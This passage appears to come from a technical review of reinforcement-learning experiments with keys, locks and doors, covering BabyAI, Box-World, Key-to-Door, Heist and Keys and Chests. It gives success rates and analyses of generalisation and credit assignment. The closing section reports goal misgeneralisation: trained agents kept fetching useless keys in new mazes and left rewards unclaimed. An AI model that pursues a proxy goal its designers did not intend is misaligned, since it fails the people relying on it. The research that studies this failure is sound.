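Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues also tested whether skills from one level help on another. After learning to go to a named object in one room, the network needed 71,000 to 89,000 demonstrations to learn to pick objects up, compared with 204,000 to 241,000 without that training, so some of what it had learned was useful again. But learning the first skill takes at least 149,000 demonstrations, so the total is no smaller unless the network reuses the skill in several tasks. Practice at finding the only object in a set of rooms, where the instruction does not matter, did not help the network learn to find a named object in the same kind of rooms. It needed 444,000 to 602,000 demonstrations after the practice, compared with 341,000 to 409,000 without it.

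### Locked doors that the instruction leaves out

None of the six levels in the table above has locked doors. For levels that do, the available figures are success rates after training on a million demonstrations. The "boss level" in the table below is BabyAI's hardest and combines every kind of instruction with doors that may be locked.

| Level | Original network | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a named object, several rooms | 99.4% | 100% |
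| Unlock a door, as instructed | 98.4% | 100% |
| Go to a named object, with unlocking unstated | 87.2% | 84.0% |
| Boss level | 77% | 90.4% |

Version 1.1 reached 100% on going to objects and on unlocking doors when told to, but only 84.0% when it had to unlock a door to reach an object. This was its lowest score on any level and the only one below the original version's, but each score comes from 512 test episodes, so the 3.2-point drop could easily be chance. The 13.4-point rise on the boss level is too large to explain that way, although Hui and colleagues trained only one network per level, and another training run might have given a somewhat different score.

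The experiment does not show that the low score with unstated unlocking came from a failure to combine two known skills. Each level had its own network, so the one that scored 84.0% had never trained on the other two levels, though it had trained on a million demonstrations of the full task, including the unstated steps. These demonstrations were also the longest of any level, averaging 110 steps, compared with 82 for unlocking a door as instructed. The network may have learned to look for a key but failed to find one in time. Recording how often it picked up the right key would help settle this.

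The same random generator produced the test episodes and the demonstrations, and the researchers did not hold out any combinations of instructions. On the red-ball levels, the instruction is always the same, so only the layout can be new. The boss level has so many possible instructions that many of the long ones in the test must have been new as whole sentences. But the network had probably seen their parts, and most pairs of parts, many times in a million demonstrations. The rise from 77% to 90.4% therefore shows better performance on the kind of task the network trained on, and does not measure systematicity.

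BabyAI could provide such a test with little extra work. An experimenter could train one network to follow instructions to go to objects and to unlock doors, then test it on going to objects behind locked doors that the instruction does not mention. If it failed, the experimenter could give it a few demonstrations of the combined task, as in Wang and colleagues' robot experiment, to see whether it lacked the skills or only the link between them.

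## Box-World and longer chains of keys

In DoorKey, the agent opens one door however large the room is. Box-World lets the experimenter choose how many locks stand between the agent and its goal, so it can test productivity directly. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Box-World to test whether a network designed to compare objects performs better on new levels than an ordinary image-processing network.

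A level is a room of 12 by 12 squares, each a single pixel. The agent moves up, down, left or right. A coloured square on its own is a loose key, which the agent picks up by walking over it. Two coloured squares side by side are a box. The right-hand square is the lock, and the left-hand square shows what is inside, usually another key. To open the box, the agent walks onto the lock with a key of the same colour. This uses up the key, and the agent can then take what the box holds. One box contains a white gem, which completes the level.

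Only one sequence of boxes leads to the gem. The other boxes are distractors on dead-end branches. Opening a distractor makes the level unsolvable and ends it at once. The agent earns 1 point for each correct box and 10 for the gem, and loses 1 for a distractor. This immediate feedback on each choice makes credit assignment much easier than in DoorKey. The experimenter sets the number of boxes on the way to the gem (the solution length), the number of distractor branches and the length of those branches. Colours and positions change from level to level.

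### Looking ahead before spending a key

The level below has a solution length of three and one distractor. The agent starts without a key, and the room contains a loose red key.

| Box | Lock | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | blue key |
| B | blue | green key |
| C | green | gem |
| D | blue | yellow key |

The agent picks up the red key, which fits only box A, and gets the blue key. The blue key fits both B and D, but the agent can use it only once. If it opens D, it gets a yellow key that fits nothing, and the level ends with a score of 0. If it opens B, it gets the green key, opens C and takes the gem, for a total score of 13.

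The locks on B and D are the same colour, so the agent cannot choose between them by matching its key to a lock. It has to check what each box contains and whether that will open anything else. One further step is enough here because there is no yellow lock. If a yellow lock led to an orange key, and an orange lock to a pink key that fitted nothing, the agent would have to follow the branch further to find the dead end.

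Zambaldi and colleagues call this design forward branching. They also built levels with backward branching, where each key fits only one box. In those levels an agent can follow the rule "open the one box your key fits", which is much like the if-then rules for DoorKey.

An agent that matched colours without looking ahead would solve some forward-branching levels by luck. Suppose a level is equally likely to have any number of distractors from zero to four. If each distractor competes with a different correct box, the agent's chance of solving the level halves with every distractor, and it solves about 39% of levels on average. If all the distractors compete with the same correct box, it solves about 46%. These figures don't depend on the solution length, so they are a useful baseline for tests on longer chains.

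### Comparing every key with every lock

A convolutional network, the standard type for images, combines each square with its neighbours. It needs many layers to connect a key in one corner with a lock in another. The relational agent has two small convolutional layers, which turn the picture into a grid of cells. A list of numbers describes each cell's appearance and position. The agent then uses self-attention, the mechanism at the centre of the Transformer, to pass information between cells:

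w_ij = softmax_j (q_i · k_j ÷ √d)

new information for cell i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

The network computes three lists of d numbers from each cell: a query q, a key k and a value v. (These keys are unrelated to the keys in the game.) The score q_i · k_j is high when the key of cell j matches the query of cell i. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so cell i receives a weighted average of the values from all the cells.

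The same computation applies to every pair of cells, however far apart they are. If the network learns to give a red key and a red lock a high score, it can connect them wherever they are in the room. One round of attention relates pairs of cells. Further rounds can build on the results, for example by connecting a key to a box and the key inside that box to another lock.

Zambaldi and colleagues examined the attention weights in a trained agent and found that, in part of the network, the weights from each key were highest for the locks it could open. Matching keys and locks have the same colour, so the agent could simply have been matching colours. They therefore trained agents on arbitrary codes that did not reveal which key fitted which lock, and again found attention from keys to the locks they fitted.

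### Longer chains and new combinations

The agents trained on levels with one to four boxes on the solution path and up to four distractor branches. The branches were one box long in one version of the task and three boxes long in the other. The relational agent solved more than 98% of levels in both. A control agent, with extra convolutional layers in place of attention, solved less than 75%. Zambaldi and colleagues then tested both agents on new kinds of level without further training.

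| Test levels | Relational agent | Convolutional agent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 boxes to the gem | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 boxes to the gem | over 88% | 0% |
| 10 boxes to the gem | over 88% | 0% |
| New key–lock combinations | 97% | 13% |

The relational agent's results on longer chains are close to what compounding errors alone would produce. If all four training lengths were equally common, its 98% success rate in training corresponds to about 99.2% per box, which would give 92% for ten boxes. The control agent's success rate in training corresponds to at most 89% per box, which would give up to 50% for six boxes, but it solved only 5%. Colour matching would achieve at least 39% with the same number of distractors, so the control agent had lost even the ability to go from each key to a lock that it fits.

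A time limit may have made the longest levels harder. *Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer* (Clift, Doryn and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original experiments ended every episode after 120 steps, which the 2018 paper does not mention. Two random squares in the room are about eight moves apart on average, so a ten-box level takes nearly 100 moves even without a detour. If the limit also applied in the tests, the relational agent may have run out of time on some levels it could otherwise have solved. The limit is a much weaker explanation for the control agent's failure on six-box levels, which take only about 60 moves.

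The other test is closer to a test of systematicity. Some combinations of key and lock had appeared in training only on distractor branches, and the test levels required the agent to use them to reach the gem. An agent that had memorised which combinations led to the gem would not have learned to use these, and might have learned to avoid them. That may be part of why the control agent solved only 13% of the levels. The relational agent solved 97%, which is good evidence that it chose boxes by where they led and not by their colours alone. The test did not include new kinds of key, because the colours were already familiar from training.

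The agent could have solved the longer chains without planning ten boxes ahead. If every distractor branch is one box long, it can solve a chain of any length by opening a matching box only if the box contains the gem or a key that fits another lock. With three-box branches, the agent has to look further ahead, but how far still depends on the length of the false branch, not the length of the solution. This fits the finding that one round of attention was enough for short branches, while long branches required more.

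Each correct step also shortens the remaining chain. Once the agent has opened six of ten boxes, it has four left, as in many training levels. Only the earlier choices involve a longer chain than any in training. The agent learned a step it could repeat, which is what productivity requires here, but the task never required it to work out the whole sequence in advance.

### Judging a whole chain at once

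Klinger, Adjodah and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models*, turned Box-World into an image classification task. The network classifies each picture by whether a chain of keys and locks leads to the gem or ends at a key that fits no lock. A third type of picture shows only a coloured square.

Klinger and colleagues trained the networks on chains of one and two locks and tested them on chains of three and five. The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten training runs. F1 combines precision (of the pictures given a label, the share that should have it) with recall (of the pictures that should have the label, the share that receive it), and a perfect score is 1.

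| Network | Complete chain, 3 locks | Complete chain, 5 locks | Broken chain, 3 locks | Broken chain, 5 locks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Convolutional | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| ResNet, pre-trained on photographs | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| PrediNet | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| WReN | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

There were equal numbers of complete and broken chains, so random guessing would score about 0.5 on each. No network reached 0.5 on both. WReN, which compares parts of the picture in pairs, seems to do best on complete chains, but only because it also labelled most broken chains complete. A network that labelled every chain complete would score 0.67 on complete chains and 0 on broken ones, close to WReN's result with five locks.

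The same networks had less difficulty with long rows of squares in another experiment, where they had to tell whether a row was all red, all blue or mixed. After training on rows of one and two squares, the pre-trained ResNet scored 0.99 on mixed rows of three and 0.83 on mixed rows of five. Following a chain of keys is harder because each link combines two relations. A key is matched to the lock beside it by position and to the lock it opens by colour.

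Acting step by step may help the agent in Box-World with longer chains, because it needs to choose only the next box and the room changes to reflect what it has done. A classifier has neither advantage, and one broken link anywhere in the chain changes the right answer. However, this difference may not fully explain the results, because the classifiers could have looked for a key that fits no lock, a rule that works for chains of any length. They did not learn this rule well enough to use it on longer chains.

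The training data also differed. Each classifier was trained on 2,000 pictures of chains, while agents in Box-World typically train for a billion steps or more. The classifiers' training chains were no longer than two, which did little to favour learning a rule that could repeat, whereas the agents had trained on up to four boxes. Klinger and colleagues did not test the network from the 2018 study, and their published scores do not cover chains of one and two, so some of the networks may not have learned to handle even those. A fairer comparison would train one network on the same levels in two ways, either to choose the next box or to judge the whole chain.

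### Two keys for one gem

Most later studies changed the task or the network and measured how well agents learned, without testing them on longer chains. Clift and colleagues trained their own version of the relational agent on levels with one to five boxes. The agent, which was not held to the 120-step limit, solved over 93% of levels after 2.35 billion training steps. This supports the original training result, but they did not repeat the tests on longer chains or new combinations.

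They then made a harder version in which the gem has two locks. The agent starts with two loose keys, and each begins a separate path to one of the two keys needed for the gem. Half of the levels also contain a bridge, a box that uses up a key from one path and gives the agent a key from the other, so opening it leaves the agent one key short.

Ordinary attention scores pairs of cells. The 2-simplicial Transformer also scores groups of three, so a cell can receive information that depends on two others together. This seems suited to a gem that requires two keys. Scoring every group of three would be slow, so the network adds a few extra cells as a scratch pad and takes two members of each group from them.

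With paths of one to three boxes, this agent learned better than the relational agent. Both agents stayed at about 85% success for a time. An agent cannot fail levels that have no bridge, so if it solved all of them, it was solving about 70% of the levels that have a bridge.

There is a general rule for finding the bridge. If two boxes have the same lock but different contents, or the same contents but different locks, one of them is the bridge. When a level has both kinds of pair, the bridge is the box that belongs to both pairs. This rule works on paths of any length, so testing the agents on longer paths could have shown whether they had learned something like it. Clift and colleagues examined the attention weights instead and could not tell whether the agent was reasoning logically.

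### Memory, irrelevant squares and search

*Relational recurrent neural networks* (Santoro, Faulkner and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which the agent sees only the five-by-five patch around it and has to remember the boxes it has passed. The paper's network, which applies attention to its stored memories, solved 98% of levels with one to five boxes, compared with 73% for a recurrent convolutional network. Both networks were tested on the same range of lengths used in training.

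The KeyBox task in *Feature-Attending Recurrent Modules for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Carvalho, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) tests agents on longer levels than they trained on. The levels are longer because the map is larger and more objects are in the way, and the agent has to remember which key it is looking for. This tests memory and navigation over a greater distance, not the ability to follow a longer chain of single-use keys.

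Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, studied how the network combines its outputs for all the cells into one summary after attention. The original relational agent uses max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each feature. Adaptive pooling takes a weighted average and learns which cells matter. Brothers trained agents on small levels with a solution length of two and two distractors. Max pooling worked best when the input listed only the objects, but when the input included every square, most of them empty, max pooling did worst and adaptive pooling did best. The experiment compares learning curves, so it shows how irrelevant squares affect learning but doesn't show whether either agent could open a third box.

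*Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (Tuero, Buro and Lelis, 2025) uses search, which makes distractors less serious. A search program tries sequences of moves in a model of the level before choosing one. If it opens the wrong box, it can return to an earlier point and try another, so a mistake lengthens the search but does not end the attempt.

The method learns to propose states as sub-goals and to choose moves toward each one. It can learn from failed searches, which earlier methods would have discarded, as well as from successful ones. After a failure, it groups closely connected states and trains on getting from one group to a neighbouring one.

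Every method solved all 100 held-out levels in a 20-by-20 room. The search algorithm PHS* examined an average of 379 states per level with learned sub-goals and 767 without them, so the sub-goals roughly halved the number of states examined on new levels of the kind used in training. Tuero and colleagues did not test longer chains in Box-World, and as of December 2026 no newer study appears to have repeated the test with six, eight and ten boxes.

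## Key-to-Door and the delay before a key is used

In Key-to-Door, an agent earns nothing for taking the key until it reaches the door, and it can collect unrelated rewards in between. Feedback comes sooner in Box-World, where the agent earns a point for each correct box. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) introduced Key-to-Door in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, a paper on agents that credit past actions by recalling specific memories. In one later version, the key and door are invisible.

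An episode has three phases. The agent starts in a room with a key, continues in a room with apples that each give a reward, and ends in a room with a door. Opening the door gives a reward only if the agent took the key. The agent sees only the squares around it.

The environment moves the agent from one room to the next, so the agent can't go back for the key and never has to choose between the key and the door. The agent only has to learn that the key is worth taking. This makes Key-to-Door a good test of credit assignment, but a weaker test of sub-goals than a maze in which the agent must decide to turn away from the door.

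### Ten apples and one key

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made the key's contribution harder to detect by varying the value of the apples. In each episode, the ten apples are either all worth 1 point or all worth 10, chosen at random, and opening the door is worth 1. An agent that collects every apple earns 10 or 100 points from them, and the key adds only 1.

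Many RL methods, including the one used to train policy sketches, compare the return, the total reward from a given step onward, with a baseline, the return the agent could expect at that step. The difference is an estimate of the action's advantage. In the first room, the agent has no information about the value of the apples, so an agent that always collects them all but never uses the key has a baseline of 55. The table compares the advantage estimates for taking the key and opening the door under this baseline and under one that includes the apples' actual value.

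| | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Return with the key and door | 101 | 11 |
| Return without them | 100 | 10 |
| Advantage with them, baseline 55 | 46 | −44 |
| Advantage without them, baseline 55 | 45 | −45 |
| Advantage with them, baseline 100 or 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage without them, baseline 100 or 10 | 0 | 0 |

With the baseline of 55, taking the key looks like a serious mistake when the apples are worth little, and leaving it behind looks like a great success when they are worth a lot. This luck cancels out over many episodes, since 46 and −44 average 1 with the key, while 45 and −45 average 0 without it. However, the apples give the return a standard deviation of 45, so measuring the key's effect with a standard error of 0.5 requires 2 × 45² ÷ 0.5² = 16,200 episodes with the key and as many without it. If the agent opens the door only one time in ten after taking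 the key, the average benefit falls to 0.1, and the same relative precision requires 1.62 million episodes of each kind.

Actor-critic, a standard RL method that learns an ordinary baseline, needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door when the apples had random values. It solved the task perfectly when every apple was worth 1, even though the agent still had to wait until the last room for the key's reward. The delay alone therefore does not explain the difficulty, which comes mostly from the random value of the apples.

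### Judging the key in hindsight

Once the episode is over, the value of the apples is no longer uncertain. Mesnard and colleagues use this information in what they call counterfactual credit assignment:

advantage = G_t − V(X_t, Φ_t)

G_t is the return from step t, X_t is what the agent has observed so far, and Φ_t is a summary of the episode that can include later events. V is the expected return given X_t and Φ_t. If Φ_t contains the value of the apples, the baseline becomes 100 or 10, and the advantage is 1 with the key and 0 without it, as in the last two rows of the table.

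Φ_t must not reveal which action the agent took at step t. If it included whether the door opened, it would reveal that the agent had taken the key. The baseline would be 101 in lucky episodes with the key and 100 in lucky episodes without it, so both advantages would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing about the key. Mesnard and colleagues therefore require Φ_t to be independent of the action, given X_t. They prove that, under this condition, the average policy update stays correct and the variance of the advantage estimate is no higher than with the ordinary baseline.

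To learn such a summary, one network takes the whole episode as input and learns to produce a Φ_t that helps predict the return. A second network learns to predict the agent's action from Φ_t, and a penalty trains the first network to remove the information that makes this possible. In a trained agent, the first network gave most weight to the moments just after the agent picked up an apple and very little to the opening of the door. This agent quickly and consistently learned to use the key when the apples varied in value, and it matched actor-critic when the apples' value was fixed.

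In a simpler task with a single choice and almost no noise, there was little luck to remove, and the method did worse than an ordinary policy-gradient method. Φ_t still contained some information about the action, so the method counted as luck part of the reward that the agent had earned through its choice.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) measures the credit for each action along a known route. A Shapley value divides a joint result among its contributors according to what each adds on average. On the best route through one DoorKey-5x5 layout, taking the key earned no immediate reward but received about as much credit as unlocking the door five steps later. The credit depends on what the agent would otherwise have done, so the last moves received almost no credit when the comparison policy already walked correctly from the door to the goal.

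### Counterfactual world models

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the alternatives directly. This counterfactual world model also receives a transition that actually happened, which an ordinary world model does not, and predicts the result of a different action under the same random events. If the apples were worth 10 in the real episode, they should also be worth 10 in the alternative.

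For each real episode, their method generates three alternative continuations from states in that episode. The baseline for each of the four, counting the real one, is the average return of the other three. Since all four share the same luck, much of it cancels out, and the remaining differences come mainly from the agent's actions.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a linear version of Key-to-Door with 43 steps per episode. The agent passes a key, a series of unrelated rewards of random size, a door and a treasure. It can collect the treasure only if it took the key and then opened the door. The table gives success rates over five training runs, after about 2 million steps each.

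| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual world model | 98.16% ± 0.70 |
| PPO | 98.10% ± 1.91 |
| Same method, with a simulator in place of the model | 95.83% ± 1.20 |
| Baseline that uses the future random events | 40.3% ± 18.8 |
| Hindsight MAC, which plans with those events and the exact rules | 12.8% ± 6.0 |

PPO did as well as the counterfactual model without using counterfactuals, so this experiment does not show that an agent needs them to learn about a delayed key. The model's lead over the simulator is poor evidence that its predictions are better for learning, because agents using the model updated their policies about four times as often. They could do this because each update required fewer real episodes. The model also needed training data in pairs that share the same random events. Such pairs are easy to produce in a simulator but may not exist elsewhere.

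Counterfactuals should help most when luck is large compared with the effect of the action. In a single-choice task without keys, Kim and colleagues found that sharing the luck did not change the variance of the policy updates when there was almost no noise, but reduced it by a factor of about 45 at the highest noise level. The linear task may not have been noisy enough to hinder PPO.

### Remembering the key and learning its value

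Key-to-Door tests both memory and credit assignment. Ni and colleagues define a length for each. The memory length of a policy is the number of recent observations its choice of action depends on. The credit assignment length is the number of future steps whose rewards must be added up for the best action to have a higher total than the others.

In Key-to-Door, the credit assignment length is the whole episode, but the best policy needs only a short memory. In the last room, the agent can go to the door whether or not it has the key, because no other action is better. But predicting the reward during learning requires a long memory, since the reward depends on what happened in the first room.

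To separate the two, Ni and colleagues built a T-shaped maze in which a clue shows which way to turn at the end of a long corridor. In the passive version, the agent sees the clue at the start and only has to remember it. In the active version, the clue is one step behind the start, so the agent must first step back to see it, which helps only at the end. The 1,500-step result mentioned earlier comes from the passive version. Transformer agents failed the active version at 250 steps.

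Key-to-Door gave a similar result. Transformer and LSTM agents both struggled when the credit assignment length was 250, although Transformers did better at around 100. Extra Transformer layers helped at lengths up to 120 but not at longer ones.

### Learning from random walks

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a Transformer on recorded episodes of Key-to-Door. At each step, the network receives the past states and actions and the reward still to come in that episode, and learns to predict the recorded action. At test time, the experimenter sets the desired reward to 1, and the network produces actions consistent with that reward.

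Chen and colleagues' version has an empty middle room, so there is a delay but no apples to hide the key's effect. The recordings came from an agent that moved at random and succeeded 3.1% of the time, which implies about 31 successes in 1,000 recordings and 310 in 10,000. They compared Decision Transformer with BC and with CQL, an RL method that learns from recordings by passing estimates of future reward backwards from step to step. The table gives success rates.

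| Method | 1,000 recordings | 10,000 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| BC on successful recordings only | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| CQL | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| BC on all recordings | 1.4% | 1.6% |

BC did as well as Decision Transformer when it was trained only on successful recordings. This makes sense because the reward is always 0 or 1, so asking Decision Transformer for a reward of 1 amounts to asking it for the behaviour in the successful recordings. The agent took the key in all of those, so a learner that copies them will take it too, without working out which earlier action mattered. Each successful recording also contains the whole sequence, so the learner does not have to combine parts of different recordings.

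Both methods found nearly the shortest paths, even though the recordings were random walks. This is probably because random walks that move toward the key succeed more often, so moves toward the key are more common in the successful recordings than in the rest. A policy that favours the most common move in each place would then take a fairly direct path.

Selecting recordings by return would work less well if the middle room contained apples. If the apples were worth 1 in some recordings and 10 in others, the recordings with the highest returns would mostly be those with the more valuable apples, whether or not the agent had taken the key. Chen and colleagues did not test this version.

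Chen and colleagues also trained another version of the network to predict the reward as well as the actions. Its reward prediction changed with events during the episode, and its attention concentrated on steps near the key pick-up and the arrival at the door. This is further evidence that the network had linked the key to the reward. But they describe no difference in layout between training and test, so the result does not show that the agent could fetch a key from somewhere else.

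### Starting next to the door

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) changes the agent's starting position after training. The environment, Key2Door, is a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 6, a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent observes its position and whether it has the key. In training, it always starts at position 2, near the key. At test, it starts at position 6, next to the door, so it has to walk away from the door to fetch the key.

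A trained agent that follows its usual route always has the key by the time it reaches position 3. It can therefore treat its position as a sign that it has the key and ignore the key itself. This works in training, but from the new start the agent walks straight to the door without the key.

Suau found that this habit depends on the training signal. One group of agents learned from Q-values (the expected return of each action) and another from advantages. At position 6, moving to the door has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. An update based on Q-values therefore makes the move more likely when the agent has the key, but a failure without the key does not make it less likely.

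The advantage counts against moving to the door without the key. For an agent that acts at random and considers only its position, the advantage of this move is 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. For one that takes the best action 90% of the time, it is 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it. As failures become rarer, each one changes the policy more, and further successes hardly change it.

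PPO agents trained on advantages did well from both starts, while those trained on Q-values did poorly from the new one. However, most PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch of experience, and when Suau did this, the agents again failed from the new start. Kim and colleagues measured PPO's 98.10% on the linear task without changing the start, so that score doesn't show whether their agents had learned to check for the key.

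The agents had probably been in the new starting situation early in training, because an agent moving at random lacks the key in about 17% of its visits to position 6. The key and door also stayed where they were. Suau's test shows whether an agent still responds to a missing key after long practice on one route, but not whether it can find a key in a new place.

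## Heist and Keys and Chests in unseen mazes

Heist is a video game in which an agent steals a gem from a maze. Up to three coloured locks block its path, and each opens only with a key of its colour. A program generates the mazes, so the walls, keys and locks differ from level to level, unlike in Suau's corridor. Researchers have used Heist to test both RL agents and imitation learners in mazes they had not seen. In a variant called Keys and Chests, agents learned to fetch keys in new mazes but kept fetching them when they already had more than they could use.

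### Training levels and unseen levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Heist as one of the 16 games in the Procgen benchmark. The agent sees the maze from above in a 64 by 64 pixel image. The colours of the walls and background vary between levels, so an agent may fail in a new level because the level looks unfamiliar, even if the agent can put the steps in the right order.

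Heist has no distractors like those in Box-World. Each key fits only the lock of its own colour, so the agent cannot waste one. If it explores everywhere it can reach, takes every key and opens every lock it has a key for, it will eventually get to the gem. Heist therefore tests whether an agent can carry out familiar steps in a new maze, and requires little planning about which key to use.

In the standard test, an agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps and then plays levels drawn from all those the generator can produce. A Heist episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the agent plays each training level at least about 400 times, which gives it many chances to memorise routes.

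In most of the games, PPO agents did much better on their training levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes PPO's gap as significant in all 16 games, including Heist. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels. An agent that memorised each level separately would find more levels harder, so this suggests that what the agents learned in one level helped them in others. According to Zisselman and colleagues, methods did only slightly better than a random walk in unseen Heist levels until 2023.

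Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but their scores on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

The unseen levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so they have the same range of locks. They test new arrangements but not longer chains. The standard game gives a reward only for the gem, so a low score does not show whether the agent missed the first key or got stuck at the last lock.

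### Learning which step comes next

*Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Moon, Yeom and colleagues, 2023) used Heist to test a method that trains the agent's network to represent which step it will complete next. The method was developed for Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe, many of which require earlier ones. Ordinary PPO already learned some of this. A simple classifier that read the activations of a PPO agent's network named the next achievement correctly 44.9% of the time, about ten times the rate of random guessing, but the median probability it gave the right answer was only 0.24.

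Their method, achievement distillation, strengthens this information between rounds of ordinary PPO training, using the agent's own recorded episodes. Each time the agent earns a reward for something new, the program describes the achievement by how the network's representation of the screen changed at that moment. It then adjusts the network so that the situations and actions leading up to an achievement have representations similar to that of the achievement itself. It does this by minimising

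−log [ e^(s⁺/λ) ÷ (e^(s⁺/λ) + e^(s⁻/λ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between an achievement and a moment that led up to it, s⁻ is the similarity between the same achievement and a random moment from the episode, and λ sets how much small differences between the two similarities affect the loss. If they are equal, the loss is about 0.69. If s⁺ is 0.8, s⁻ is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the loss is about 0.05.

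The program also pairs up achievements that seem to be the same in two episodes and makes their representations more alike. In Heist, the network should then represent opening the blue lock similarly in different mazes, whatever the colour of the walls. The policy also receives the representation of the latest achievement, which helps it track the agent's progress.

None of this changes the agent's reward. While the network learns to predict achievements, a penalty discourages changes in the policy's choices, so the agent's behaviour improves mainly when PPO later uses the new representations. In Crafter, the classifier's accuracy rose to 73.6% and its median confidence to 0.752.

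In Heist, achievement distillation raised PPO's score from 29.6 to 71.0. These scores must be the percentage of episodes in which the agent stole the gem, since an agent could earn at most 16 points per episode (2 for each of three locks and 10 for the gem). A level with three locks has seven sub-goals (three keys, three locks and the gem). If every level had three locks and errors were independent, the success rate per sub-goal would have risen from about 84% to about 95%.

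Moon and colleagues added the rewards for opening locks, which made credit assignment easier for both agents. The agents trained for 25 million steps on the hard setting, and the paper describes no separate test levels. If the generator supplied a new maze for every episode, most mazes were new to the agents, as in the largest DoorKey rooms. Even so, the scores measure how well each agent learned the game as a whole, not how much of the performance gap between training and unseen levels the method would close. The method also helped PPO in a six-room MiniGrid maze with keys and doors.

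### Demonstrators who could not see the maze

Zisselman and colleagues used Heist to study how a demonstrator's view of the task affects behavioural cloning. People recorded 20 successful episodes for each of 200 training levels in the easy setting. Some players saw the whole maze, while the "blindfolded" players saw only the area immediately around the agent and had to search for the keys, the locks and the gem. Both sets of recordings contained the full image, so the learners got the same kind of input and differed only in the behaviour they copied. Each policy had a recurrent layer, so it could remember where it had already searched.

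Both policies came close to the maximum score on the training levels. On unseen levels, the policy that copied the blindfolded players kept improving as training went on, while the other policy's score fell slightly. The exact figures in the table are for Maze, a similar Procgen game with cheese to find and no keys. They are average scores out of 10 on unseen mazes, after training on 100 mazes.

| Players | Recordings | Total steps | Score on unseen mazes |
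|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the whole maze | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Saw the whole maze | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

Blindfolded players took almost twice as many steps per maze, so their recordings contain more data. In Maze, the extra data does not explain their advantage, because doubling the amount of ordinary data hardly helped. The researchers describe no such check for Heist.

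A more likely explanation is that the two groups chose their moves differently. A player who sees the whole maze walks straight to the key, so each move depends on the entire layout, and the learner can fit the recordings by memorising a route for each maze. A player who sees only the nearby squares has to search, and people search in much the same way in every maze.

Zisselman and colleagues support this with a theoretical upper limit on the learner's shortfall in new levels. One term in the limit grows with √(I/m), where I measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour relies on information about the particular level, and m is the number of levels demonstrated. Halving I reduces this term as much as doubling m. A blindfolded demonstrator loses little reward in Heist, because the gem earns the same reward however long the route.

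An agent that searches well can succeed in Heist without learning what keys are for. If it goes down every open corridor, it will find the keys and locks in an order that works. To test whether it has learned what keys do, an experimenter could look at episodes in which the agent passes a lock before it finds the key. An agent that has learned this should go straight back to the lock, while one that is only searching should keep exploring new corridors.

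A real robot arm that fitted pegs into holes gave a similar result. It trained on a square and a star and then tried new shapes. When the demonstrators had seen the holes clearly, the robot succeeded in 20% of attempts with a plus-shaped peg and 17% with an ellipse. When a mask had hidden the hole's shape from the demonstrators, the robot's success rates were 100% and 96%. Hiding too much lowered them to 21% and 54%, in a test where visual noise was so strong that the demonstrators themselves succeeded only 58% of the time.

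### Keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues turned Heist into Keys and Chests, following an idea that Matthew Barnett published in 2019. The agent moves through a maze with several keys and chests, picking up any key it reaches. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The PPO agents trained on 100,000 generated levels, ten times as many as it took to close the gap between training and test performance in the original Procgen games, so memorisation is unlikely to explain their behaviour at test.

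Suppose a training level has three keys and six chests, and a test level has six keys and three chests. The agent can open at most three chests in either level. The table shows how many extra chests each key lets the agent open.

| Key collected | Training level | Test level |
|---|---|---|
| First, second or third | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth, fifth or sixth | no such key | 0 |

In training, every key is worth a point. An agent that takes every key and opens chests along the way earns almost as much as the best possible policy, which would differ mainly in the order in which it visits them. "Collect keys" and "open chests" therefore lead to nearly the same behaviour and reward. The agent never meets a key it has no use for, so it gets no practice at leaving one behind.

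In the test levels, the agents took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally, an agent tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. It then kept trying until the episode ended and left the remaining chests closed.

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation still acts competently but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. The CoinRun agents that ignored the moved coin had learned to go in one direction, whereas the Keys and Chests agents had learned a real sub-goal but pursued it as an end in itself.

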